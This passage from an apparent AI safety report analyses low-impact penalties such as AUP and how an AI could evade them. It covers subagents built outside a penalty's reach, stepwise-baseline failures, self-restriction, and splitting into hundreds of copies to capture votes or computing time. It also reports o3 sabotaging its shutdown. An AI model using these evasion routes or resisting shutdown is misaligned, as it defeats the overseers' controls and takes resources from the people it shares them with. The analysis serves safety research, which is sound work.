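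Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both difficulties. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a strong AI considers several actions and a group of overseers scores each one. An overseer can be a smaller model, a rule of thumb or any other function that produces a number. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ_t Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

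U is the strong AI's score for the action, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Δ is the AUP penalty with arbitrary scores in place of attainable utilities. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good, since Δ grows whenever an overseer scores an action differently from the default.

After each step the system adjusts the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

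The loss ℓ_t is a number from 0 to 1 for the harm done at that step, α is the average loss the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Harm above the target raises the weight, and harmless steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over steps 0 to t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the system always choose the default. The second term shrinks towards zero, so the average eventually settles at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default is harmless and that every other action changes at least one overseer's score.

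In the main experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, each patch with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch was the default.

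| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its lower targets, but with a 5% target the system solved only half as many issues as it did without a penalty. Performance fell less in a text-based adventure game, where a 10% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% of steps without a penalty to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

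The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method suits harms that people can detect promptly and survive. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches were bad because they had asked for the vulnerabilities. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such information is often scarce in real use, and that controlling a long-run average doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes.

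### Creation as one of the scores

An overseer can score anything, so one could give 1 to every action that starts a new agent and 0 to every other action, or could count agents. The guarantee may require an overseer like this. If every overseer gives copying the same score as doing nothing, Δ is zero, and the AI will copy itself whenever that helps with its task, however large λ is.

The people's share would make a weaker score than a count that adds 1 for each new agent, however many already exist. Overman and Bayati show that a weight of B/κ is always sufficient, where B is the most the AI can gain by departing from the default and κ is the smallest Δ of any harmful action. If the share is the only score, Δ is 0.0097 for the first copy and 0.0001 for the last, so preventing the last copy could take a weight about a hundred times larger than preventing the first.

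Scoring the creation of an agent doesn't make the system treat it as harmful, because λ responds to losses, which someone has to define separately. If the loss covers only noticeable harm at each step, a single copy will usually count as harmless, and λ will fall. With the settings from the adventure game, where η is 0.1 and the target is 10%, each such step lowers λ by 0.01, so the AI's copying would gradually reduce the penalty for more copying.

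The designer could count every unapproved copy as a full loss. The guarantee would then apply, but it would limit the rate of copying rather than the total number of copies. A 5% target allows one copy every twenty steps on average, which adds up to 899 in about 18,000 steps, and copies that persist would accumulate. A target of zero would limit the total, because the weight λ could then never fall. But a few early losses could leave λ so high that the AI would choose its default from then on, even when a task needed a harmless ten-second helper.

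## Why a created agent can act outside its creator's penalty

In the cluster, an AI that made 899 copies at once and controlled them scored 89.9 under AUP, while an AI that made the same copies but didn't control them scored at most 0.9. In a 2020 series of posts, Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the low-impact paper with Levinstein, traced this kind of gap to the formulas. If a measure depends on what one agent could do, another agent's actions may not affect it, even if the first agent built the second.

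### A robot that can build another robot

Armstrong's example is a small grid world with one robot in a very long corridor. The robot's task is to get a blue button pressed, and it earns the reward no matter which robot stands on the button. The only auxiliary goal in its AUP penalty involves a red button unrelated to the task, so the robot is penalized whenever it changes how soon it could reach the red button itself.

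No robot can walk to the red button. But alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The quickest way to reach the red button is to step on the nearest glowing square and teleport, so the penalty discourages the robot from approaching one.

At first the penalty works. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. If the penalty is heavy enough, it zigzags along the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one. It reaches the blue button slowly and never teleports.

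Armstrong then adds parts that the robot can use to build another robot. The builder stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so it incurs no penalty, and stands still once it has finished. The new robot walks into the nearest alcove, gains the power to teleport and jumps to the blue button. The builder gets its reward, and a robot now has the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent. Building is worthwhile as long as walking to the blue button would take three turns longer.

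To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that robots can walk to the red button, that reaching it is worth 1, and that each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9, an illustrative discount. A robot eight steps away then has an ability of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and a robot two steps away has 0.9² = 0.81.

| Who walks from eight steps away to two | Builder's ability before | Builder's ability after | Builder's penalty |
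|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| An independent robot it has built | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

### Inherited rules and control

A new robot can act outside the penalty even if it has the same objective as its builder, penalty included. Armstrong assumes that it does have the same objective. The copied penalty still applies to changes in the builder's ability, so the new robot has a reason to keep the builder's ability steady but no reason to limit its own. A designer could write a penalty that applies to whichever robot is running the code, but the builder's own penalty gives the builder no reason to pass on that version.

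Keeping the builder's ability steady is only a mild constraint on a powerful new robot, because it can help or hinder the weaker builder as needed. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the new robot takes the builder apart. The builder's score stays the same because the new robot is committed to delivering the builder to the red button on request, as quickly as the builder could have got there before. The builder never makes the request, but its score depends on what it could achieve by doing so.

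*Low impact agency* points out that a subagent gets around the penalty only if its creator doesn't control it when it begins to act. Otherwise its actions are effectively the creator's own. AUP measures the builder's ability by the best result it could get by any means, including giving orders. If an obedient robot could carry the builder to the red button in two steps, the builder's ability would rise to 0.81, and the builder would incur the same penalty of 0.38 as if it had walked.

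So AUP penalizes a creator more for an obedient helper than for an independent one. This is usually backwards for safety, because people can often stop an obedient helper by giving orders to its creator.

### Which penalties a subagent undermines

The result depends on the baseline and on whether the measure penalizes gains in ability or losses.

Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* proves that every impact measure fails with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the new robot exists, the builder does nothing, so the actual world and the baseline world are identical and any measure of the difference between them is zero. This applies even to twenty billion questions, a non-indexical measure, because the baseline restarts at every step with the new robot already in it.

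A whole-episode baseline compares the actual world with one in which the builder never did anything. The new robot doesn't exist in that world, so its effects count as part of the difference. The "twenty billion questions" measure then works as intended, because a change in the air pressure in Dhaka counts equally whichever robot caused it.

For indexical measures with a whole-episode baseline, Armstrong compares two quantities. Let P(builder) be the best result the builder could achieve at some auxiliary goal, given how the new robot would respond. Let P(pair) be the best result the two could achieve if both of them pursued that goal. The pair can always do at least as well:

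P(pair) ≥ P(builder).

A penalty on losing ability gets smaller as P rises, so the pair's penalty can't exceed the builder's. If the builder avoids losing ability, the pair does too. But a penalty on gaining ability gets larger as P rises, and limiting P(builder) doesn't limit P(pair). P(builder) can stay at 0.43 while P(pair) rises to almost 1.

A weaker restriction on gains remains. The builder always has the option to carry on as it is, so its best attainable result can't be worse than what the pair actually achieves. If P(builder) stays low, the pair can't do very well at the auxiliary goal. Armstrong's new robot may therefore acquire the power to teleport but may not use it to put the builder on the red button. He says that attainable utility roughly turns into twenty billion questions, since it now restricts what happens rather than what could happen. But designers pick auxiliary goals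 as indicators of power, sometimes at random, and a ban on achieving a few random goals doesn't protect people much.

AUP penalizes both gains and losses, but only the penalty on losses carries over to the pair of creator and created agent. Armstrong remarks that it would have been better for the penalty on gains to carry over instead.

| Measure | Can the AI create a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize a stepwise penalty? | Does it neutralize a whole-episode penalty? |
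|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The answer in the first column is "yes" for twenty billion questions because the penalty stays at zero until one of the listed features changes. The relative reachability penalty also stays at zero until some state becomes harder to reach, as long as the designer's list of states doesn't mention subagents. Creating a subagent without penalty is harder under AUP, because a useful new machine normally makes its builder more powerful, and AUP penalizes gains in power.

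The "no" for relative reachability offers less reassurance than it seems to, because gaining power weakens this measure even without a subagent that escapes control. *Low impact agency* notes that a powerful agent can do a great deal while keeping every state within its reach. The AI that could delete its 899 copies with one command was an example of this. A whole-episode baseline also brings back the offsetting problem.

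### Whether building the robot would trigger the penalty

Armstrong expects critics to focus on how the new agent gets built. The parts in his grid are conveniently placed, so the builder never has to move nearer to a glowing square to use them. In a more complex world, AUP might penalize some step in the construction.

His general argument covers the case in which an AI can create the subagent in a single action. AUP scores an action by considering what would happen if the AI then abandoned its task and pursued an auxiliary goal. Suppose the new agent would dismantle itself in that situation. The AI's prospects would then be the same as if it had never created the agent, so the penalty is zero. But the AI never actually abandons its task, so the new agent survives.

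This shows that creating an agent without a penalty is possible in principle, but not that an AI could assemble such an agent over hundreds of steps, each with its own score. Armstrong infers that a superintelligent AI could usually find a way, based on his toy example and the fact that nobody has proved it impossible. That is a good reason not to treat AUP as a guarantee, but much weaker evidence about what any particular AI would do.

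Building a software agent may not be difficult. In the cluster, one command starts a copy of the AI. But a plain copy wouldn't necessarily dismantle itself or compensate its creator in the right circumstances, so the AI would still have to create an agent with quite specific behavior.

One reader of Armstrong's argument objected that if an AI can build agents, its ability to achieve any goal depends mostly on which agents it could build next. Specialized agents may be easier to build than general ones, so an AI that spent its time and materials on a powerful general agent might become less able to achieve each auxiliary goal. AUP penalizes losses of ability as well as gains. The objection doesn't apply to Armstrong's single-action case, where the new agent's response leaves each of the AI's abilities unchanged, but it may well apply to an AI that has to use up scarce parts.

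### Comparing over a longer period

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that adding a simulated period of inaction to the stepwise baseline would catch most subagents. In Armstrong's grid, the new robot escapes the penalty because the auxiliary goal counts only the builder's visits to the red button, and because the new robot never goes there. The designer could instead choose goals that any new agent would achieve, and the commenter suggests a reward for reaching any state of the world except the one just before the agent was created.

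Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replies that this would require a general definition of a subagent. The commenter answers that the designer only needs to recognize the starting state. That seems right, but the suggestion works only in a world that doesn't change when the AI does nothing. In a cluster where jobs start and finish every minute, the cluster leaves its starting state whether or not the AI makes a copy. Both simulations then earn the reward, so the difference between them is zero.

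Armstrong's other reply holds up better. To deter the AI from creating a subagent, the penalty for creation must be larger than the penalty for the alternatives. The penalty's weight must also be low enough to allow some useful actions. An AI that creates a subagent and then does nothing is penalized once, while an AI that does the work itself may be penalized at every step. The commenter accepts that the comparison matters and gives an example that makes the problem worse. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so a penalty measured against simulated inaction can apply to every turn of the steering wheel. Handing the driving to a new agent would replace all those penalties with one.

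In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong expects using a simulated period to give results similar to those of a whole-episode baseline, because the comparison works like such a baseline starting when the subagent is created. During the simulation, the subagent can't achieve the auxiliary goals without affecting the score, but it can become able to achieve them.

The designer can add up the differences over the simulated period in two ways:

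|Σ_τ γ^τ (V(s_τ) − V(s′_τ))| or Σ_τ γ^τ |V(s_τ) − V(s′_τ)|.

V is the builder's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal, s_τ is the simulated world τ steps after the builder creates the subagent, and s′_τ is the world at the same moment if the builder did nothing instead. The discount γ makes later differences count for less. The formula on the right is stricter because, unlike the one on the left, it doesn't let a gain at one moment cancel a loss at another.

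Armstrong argues that a subagent could get around even the stricter version of the penalty. Almost every term in the penalty describes a situation that never arises, in which the builder waits for τ steps and then starts pursuing an auxiliary goal. If the subagent can tell that it isn't in such a situation, the penalty hardly restricts it.

A commenter doubts that a subagent could keep the abilities equal for every goal and every waiting time unless it did nothing, and asks to see this worked out in the grid. Armstrong agrees that the argument needs examples. He also says that if a subagent couldn't tell immediately which situation it was in, it would have to preserve its power to influence many goals. The objection still partly holds, because a longer comparison makes the evasion considerably harder and Armstrong's answer depends on the subagent knowing what its creator intends to do.

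### Turner's revision

Alex Turner, the lead author of the AUP paper, revised the formula in 2020, partly to deal with Armstrong's examples. He reasoned that an AI usually seeks power in order to achieve its own goal. If the penalty measures its ability to achieve some other goal, the AI may find a way to increase one ability without increasing the other. So he dropped the auxiliary goals and penalized increases in the AI's ability to do its main task:

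Penalty = λ · max(E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Here V is the most reward the AI could expect from its main task from a given state onwards, s is the present state, s_a is the state after an action, and s_∅ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator leaves out the action's immediate reward, so the AI isn't penalized for earning it. It also leaves out losses of ability. Q(s, ∅) is the reward the AI could expect if it did nothing for one step and then did its best, so the denominator is the reward it would expect to lose by waiting one step. Turner chose this denominator so that the penalty would no longer shrink as the AI became more powerful.

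In a small test world with an off-switch, the original AUP agent disabled the switch at weights up to 1, while the revised agent did so only at weights up to 0.125.

The revision handles the simplest version of Armstrong's grid. The builder earns its reward whichever robot presses the blue button, so a new robot that can teleport to the button improves the builder's prospects, and creating it incurs a penalty. The new robot could keep the builder's prospects down only by withholding the reward that made it worth building.

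Armstrong had two answers, which Turner published with the revision. A builder that has finished can still avoid any penalty by doing nothing. The penalty for the building itself can also disappear, because the formula compares each turn of work with a turn of inaction. If the new robot would start its task at the same time either way, for instance because it would wait a turn if finished early, the extra turn of work doesn't improve the builder's prospects. The formula then measures no gain at any stage, even though the builder ends up with a powerful robot working for it.

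Turner largely accepted this objection. He thought it probably pointed to a fault in the design that somebody could repair, as had happened with several earlier objections, but he took the fact that it had survived all his changes as some evidence that it was harder to fix. He was less hopeful when he spoke to Filan (2021), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. He leaned toward thinking that there was no clean way to stop a very capable AI from taking power while still designing it to maximize some utility function, though he thought a penalty on large increases in the AI's ability to pursue its main goal might still make sense.

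Turner also told Filan that a perfect measure might not be enough. If companies could set the limit on their AIs' impact, competition would push them to raise it, and one company raising it too far could be very bad for everyone.

He has since added a note to his revision calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. In his view, rewards during training shape what a system learns, but the system needn't go on to pursue reward. This also matters for Armstrong's argument, in which the robots calculate the formula exactly and choose whatever scores best. A trained model might never discover the gap in its penalty, or it might create agents for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

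### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong sees subagents as the clearest example of a more general flaw. AUP measures what an AI could do, which the AI can change by restricting its own future actions.

In the version where robots can walk to the red button, suppose the direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The robot goes from eight steps away from the red button to two, then back to eight. AUP penalizes both the gain in ability and the loss, for a total of 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76. If the robot can permanently lock itself out of the red button before it sets off, its ability falls from 0.43 to 0. That incurs a single penalty of 0.43, after which the robot can take any route without further penalty. In Armstrong's own example, the robot blocks itself only for a limited number of turns, enough to walk straight to the blue button.

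A robot that locks itself out of a button may be harmless, but the penalty then no longer influences where it goes. A subagent that holds its creator back affects the penalty formula in the same way as a lock, and it can also do the creator's work. A rule against building robots would therefore leave much of the problem in place. *Low impact agency* adds that an AI could persuade a human to act for it instead of creating anything.

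### Subagents and rolling boulders

A designer might leave the penalty unchanged and forbid the AI to create subagents, or add the subagents' abilities to the AI's own score. Either rule requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent to a boulder rolling down a hill, which continues to have effects after the AI that pushed it has stopped acting. Most people would say that the boulder isn't an agent. But the AI could fit it with a rudder, then a sensor that turns the rudder away from trees, and then a program that chooses where the boulder should go. It is hard to say which addition makes the boulder an agent.

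Armstrong's preliminary notes, *Tackling the subagent problem*, explain why an approximate definition of a subagent may not be good enough. For a very wide range of goals, creating a powerful subagent that shares the goal is a good way to achieve it. The subagent can also evade many other restrictions on its creator, such as a limit on resources or a ban on leaving a certain area. A capable AI would therefore have a strong incentive to look for gaps in the definition, and might build something that did everything a subagent would do but fell just outside that definition.

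Only some penalties require a definition of an agent. Twenty billion questions with a whole-episode baseline doesn't need one, because it counts only effects and so treats a boulder and a robot alike. But a designer who wants to penalize an increase in the number of agents, or give all agents with one creator a single vote, has to decide which things are agents.

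## Deciding how many agents there are

In the computing cluster, each account in the registration system counts as one user. Elsewhere a designer has to choose what counts as one agent, and the choice can change the total enormously. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with their story of the household assistant and its seventeen copies.

### One story, six totals

Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant is a future version of Claude. Some of the copies consult a service based on GPT-7, a model from another company. The small agents that probe the routers are based on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, and consult MeshBoost, an AI service that maps networks. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the copies. The logs later show that a Claude nobody can identify approved one of the routes.

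No number is given for some kinds of agent, so suppose there are fifteen Qwen agents and one each of GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost. Suppose also that GPT-7 holds separate conversations with four of the Claudes, that the first Claude and its copies share one memory, and that the Qwen agents share another.

| Unit | Total | What makes up the total |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 | Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and the models behind Alexa and MeshBoost |
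| Running instance | 37 | 19 Claudes, 15 Qwens, GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost |
| Conversation | 40 | The same, but with four for GPT-7 |
| Memory | 6 | The first Claude and its copies, the unidentified Claude, the Qwens, and one for each of the others |
| Shared goals | 1 or more | 1 if they all want a faster connection, 2 if some are secretly building a botnet |
| Human principal | 2 | The householder and whoever runs MeshBoost |

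A limit of ten agents would allow the whole operation if the unit were the model, the memory or the human, and forbid it if the unit were the instance or the conversation. Counting by weights would be useless in the cluster, because the AI and its 899 copies all have the same weights and would count as one agent. It also isn't always clear which models count as the same. Alexa currently runs on a custom version of Claude, according to Arbel and colleagues, so a designer would have to decide how much customization makes a new model.

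Instances are harder to count than they look because data centers don't keep a separate machine for each conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that one processor can handle many conversations at once, and that a single conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) describes clusters that interweave the computations for many chats. The total of 37 therefore depends on the assumption that each AI has a process to itself.

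Philosophers who ask which parts of these systems might have minds have mostly settled on something like the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads, not to models or pieces of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin agree about the hardware, but if a service switches to a different model partway through a conversation, they count two minds where Chalmers counts one. Their reason is that a model stores intermediate results that shape its later words, and a new model would receive the words but not the stored results. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", for example, researchers found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it had written the line. A different model taking over partway through might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin also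 take seriously counting by persona, which would give two minds if the helpful assistant gradually turned into another stable character, even without a change of model.

If agents are counted by memory, several conversations can count as one agent. The 2026 benchmark *Identity Is More Than Recall* tests each agent in 32 separate conversations, and the agent loads the same private identity file at the start of each one. The benchmark treats the installed files as what persists, so the 32 conversations count as one agent.

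There may be no single right answer to how many agents there are. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw an AI's identity boundary, including around the instance, the model or the persona, and Beckmann and Butlin think it possible that no one solution will prove correct. A designer who wants to limit the effects of creating agents needs a reason for choosing one unit over another, but can choose without knowing which units have minds.

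### Thin and thick identity

For Arbel and colleagues, the reason is accountability, which requires two kinds of identification. One kind, thin identity, connects each act of an AI to a human responsible for it. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thin identity requires telling AIs apart only well enough to avoid blaming one person for what another person's AI did.

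Registered agents can far outnumber the humans who own them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised itself as an ecosystem of 1.5 million autonomous agents (Roytburg 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). The security company Wiz examined the site's database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that only 17,000 humans owned these agents, about 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The number of AIs on Moltbook was therefore neither 1.5 million nor 17,000, and nobody could have worked it out from the register.

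Better registration would solve only part of this problem. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an agent by a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behavior, a cryptographic key and a delegation from a responsible human. They assume that attackers can easily copy models and register valid identities for the copies. Under this scheme, the AI in the cluster and its copies might share one model fingerprint and one responsible human but have 900 different keys. The keys would show which copy did what, but not whether the AI and its copies were 900 agents or one.

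Thick identity is meant to sort AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the unit that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because owners often can't predict or monitor what their AIs do. They imagine a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee murdered people, but could never punish the employee. Wal-Mart might screen its staff more carefully, but the employee, who could most easily prevent the murders, would have no legal reason to refrain.

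Their example of how to count agents involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law should treat them as two agents. Now suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter this pair, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

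Arbel and colleagues count one agent for each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires, a principle they trace to John Locke. On Locke's account, mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states characteristically do. Arbel and colleagues need only the behavioral version, in which a group of AIs counts as one agent if it acts as though it were rationally pursuing one set of goals, whether or not it is conscious.

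By this principle, the 900 AIs in the cluster are one agent if they share a job and don't mind which of them finishes it, and 900 agents if each cares only about finishing its own. The people's share is 10% in both cases, so a rule meant to protect that share can't rely on thick identity, though thick identity does help a court decide whom to punish.

It is also hard to tell how far an AI's concern extends to its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the evidence is weak, because the warning may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

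### Six difficulties in counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to finding these bundles, and in the end propose AI-run corporations as a legal way around them.

In the swarm of seventeen copies, one copy measures the connection while another consults an outside service, and it is hard to tell whether each has its own goal or only part of a shared one. Counting agents is harder still when different models coordinate. Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa come from different companies but can work together smoothly, so a designer who looked for groups only among copies of the same model would miss this one.

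An agent can also change gradually: an AI might receive new weights, then new instructions, then new memories, with no obvious point at which it became a different agent. A rule that limits the creation of agents might wrongly count a routine update as a creation, or it might fail to cover an AI that rewrites an existing agent bit by bit to gain an ally.

When an AI creates and destroys agents quickly, the total depends on whether somebody counts the agents created over a period or those running at one moment. Suppose an AI starts a helper every ten seconds and each helper lasts ten seconds. It creates 8,640 agents a day, but only one is running at any moment.

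When an AI copies itself, it can be unclear which agent is new. The AI can copy its weights alone, its weights and instructions, or both of these along with its entire conversation so far. After a complete copy, both agents have the same memories and an equally good claim to be the original. Anyone applying a rule that exempts the original has to choose between them, which is unnecessary if the rule depends only on the total number of agents.

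The last difficulty is that researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights. They have to infer them from behavior, but two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or pursue the same goal in different ways. The agents may also benefit from being miscounted. For example, 900 separate agents would benefit from looking like one if their number were limited, and a single agent would benefit from looking like many if each agent had a vote.

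### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agents based on experiments instead of guesses about goals. It defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

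Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about it, the two results swap and the mouse starts choosing left.

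The full procedure also counts agents:

1. List the variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a rule for how it responds to its causes.
2. Change one rule at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which rules adapt.
3. Cut a variable off from its effects. If its rule stops adapting, it was adapting for the sake of those effects, so the variable is a decision.
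4. Cut an outcome off from its own effects. If a decision still adapts to changes in that outcome, the decision is aimed at the outcome itself.
5. Join each decision to the outcomes it is aimed at. Each connected group is one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions, one of which is that different agents' decisions and goals form separate groups. The procedure fails when a human and a robot share a single goal, because it joins all their decisions together and counts them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix, but it is the answer Arbel and colleagues want for the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. The procedure would also count the 900 AIs in the cluster as one agent if they shared a goal. It would not count an AI that fully shared its user's goal as an additional agent, which would be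 a large loophole in any limit on the number of agents.

Fixed scripts also make agents hard to count. A script that requests computing time every hour, whatever happens, isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the time became useless. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat, which would keep switching on a heater that somebody had modified to cool the room. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. If the AI in the cluster registered 899 scripts instead of copies, a count that ignored how the scripts were created would include only one agent, and the people would still be left with 10% of the computing time.

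### Agents relative to a frame

The result of the causal test depends on which variables the experimenter lists. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one part, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The test identifies two agents with different goals when the list of variables is detailed, but only one when the list is shorter. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

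Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables, as in the causal test. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, so an observer needs some principle for dismissing goals like these. Adaptation depends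 on what counts as a change in behavior. A program that gives different answers to different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the observer regards the program as one fixed rule.

| System | Causal test | What depends on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in the cluster | An agent if it would stop requesting capacity on learning that capacity no longer helped its task | Whether the boundary encloses one copy or all 900 AIs |
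| A fixed script | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with a programmer who would have written it differently | Whether to include the programmer, and what counts as adapting |
| A company | An agent if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had changed | Whether the boundary encloses the company, a department or each employee |

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, and that nobody yet knows which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat something as an agent when doing so helps predict or explain it.

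A rule can limit the number of agents even if that number depends on the frame used to count them. Tax authorities, for example, decide what counts as a household, and the tax system works well enough without a theory of households. But people seldom rearrange their families to suit a definition, whereas an AI could split into 900 processes or merge them again within minutes.

### Heads and resources

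A designer could avoid much of the difficulty of counting agents by measuring the resources they hold instead. Suppose a hundred small agents, each with $50 and an hour of computing time a day, merge into one agent that keeps all their resources. The number of agents falls from 100 to one, but the total stays at $5,000 and 100 hours of computing time a day.

| | A hundred small agents | One merged agent |
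|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 1 |
| Computing time per day | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Money | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Votes, at one per agent | 100 | 1 |

When the hundred agents merge into one, a penalty of one point per agent falls from 100 to 1, while a penalty of one point per hour stays at 100. A limit of ten agents would forbid the original group but allow the merged agent. The merged agent may well be more dangerous, since it can put all hundred hours into one plan without having to coordinate anybody. Counting agents can also penalize too much. An AI that divided its existing hundred hours among a hundred helpers would incur a hundred times the penalty without gaining any resources.

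Measuring computing time also avoids having to decide what an agent is. A script and a copy of the AI count equally if each uses an hour. Arbel and colleagues note that an AI can't run without computing power, so some of its activity will show up in this measure whatever its goals are and however it divides itself up. The measure needs adjusting over time, because if a new model can do the same work in a tenth of the time, a limit of 100 hours will allow ten times as much work.

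Permissions are harder to add up than hours or dollars. A hundred agents with permission to read the same calendar have access to only one calendar in total. But if one agent can submit invoices and another can approve them, merging the two creates an agent that can approve its own invoices. The number of permissions is still two, so a designer would have to look for dangerous combinations as well as totals.

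A resource count works worst where an institution gives every participant an equal share of something. Suppose the 100 people and the AI in the cluster vote on how to run it, and the AI has one hour of computing time a day. It divides the hour among itself and 899 copies, so each has four seconds, enough to cast a vote. Its total computing time hasn't changed, but it now controls 900 of the 1,000 votes.

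Accounts raise a similar problem, though a resource count eventually detects it. Registering 899 copies takes almost no computing time, so that count barely changes until the cluster next divides its capacity, and by then the copies already have their shares.

For these cases, a designer could count whatever the institution hands out per head, such as accounts in the cluster or ballots in an election. This would include a script with an account and exclude a short-lived helper without one, whether or not either was an agent. The designer would need to list everything that institutions allot in this way, and update the list whenever somebody set up a new scheme with equal shares.

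## Penalizing growth in the number of agents

Once a designer has chosen what to count, such as registered accounts, the most direct way to discourage an AI from creating agents is to charge it for each one. The charge becomes a third term in Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact objective:

U = u − μR − wA, where A = max(N − N₀, 0).

As before, u is the reward for the task and μR is the weighted penalty for ordinary impact. N is the number of agents in the actual world, N₀ is the number in the baseline, and w is the penalty for each agent the AI adds. The baseline is a world in which the AI never did anything, because a baseline that restarts at every step would include each copy as soon as it existed.

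A term like this would cover copies that the AI doesn't control, which AUP mostly misses. An AI that made 899 such copies would incur 899 penalties.

No published impact measure seems to include such a term. The population penalty is therefore a proposal that combines known parts, and nobody has tested whether it would make an AI safer.

The closest precedent is *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), though their goal was efficiency rather than safety. They trained predators that hunted prey on a grid and could create more predators. A team started with two predators and could never exceed ten. It received a penalty for each predator it created, and a small penalty at every step for each living predator.

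The effect of the penalty depended on whether the predators shared the reward for a catch. When they divided 5 points per catch among themselves and creating a new predator subtracted 10, a learning method that maximized the team's total score settled on about six predators. When every predator received the full 5 points, the best policy was to create the maximum of ten, even with a penalty of 50. The grid held 42 prey, so a predator that was present for every catch would add 210 points to the team's total.

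### How many copies each fee allows

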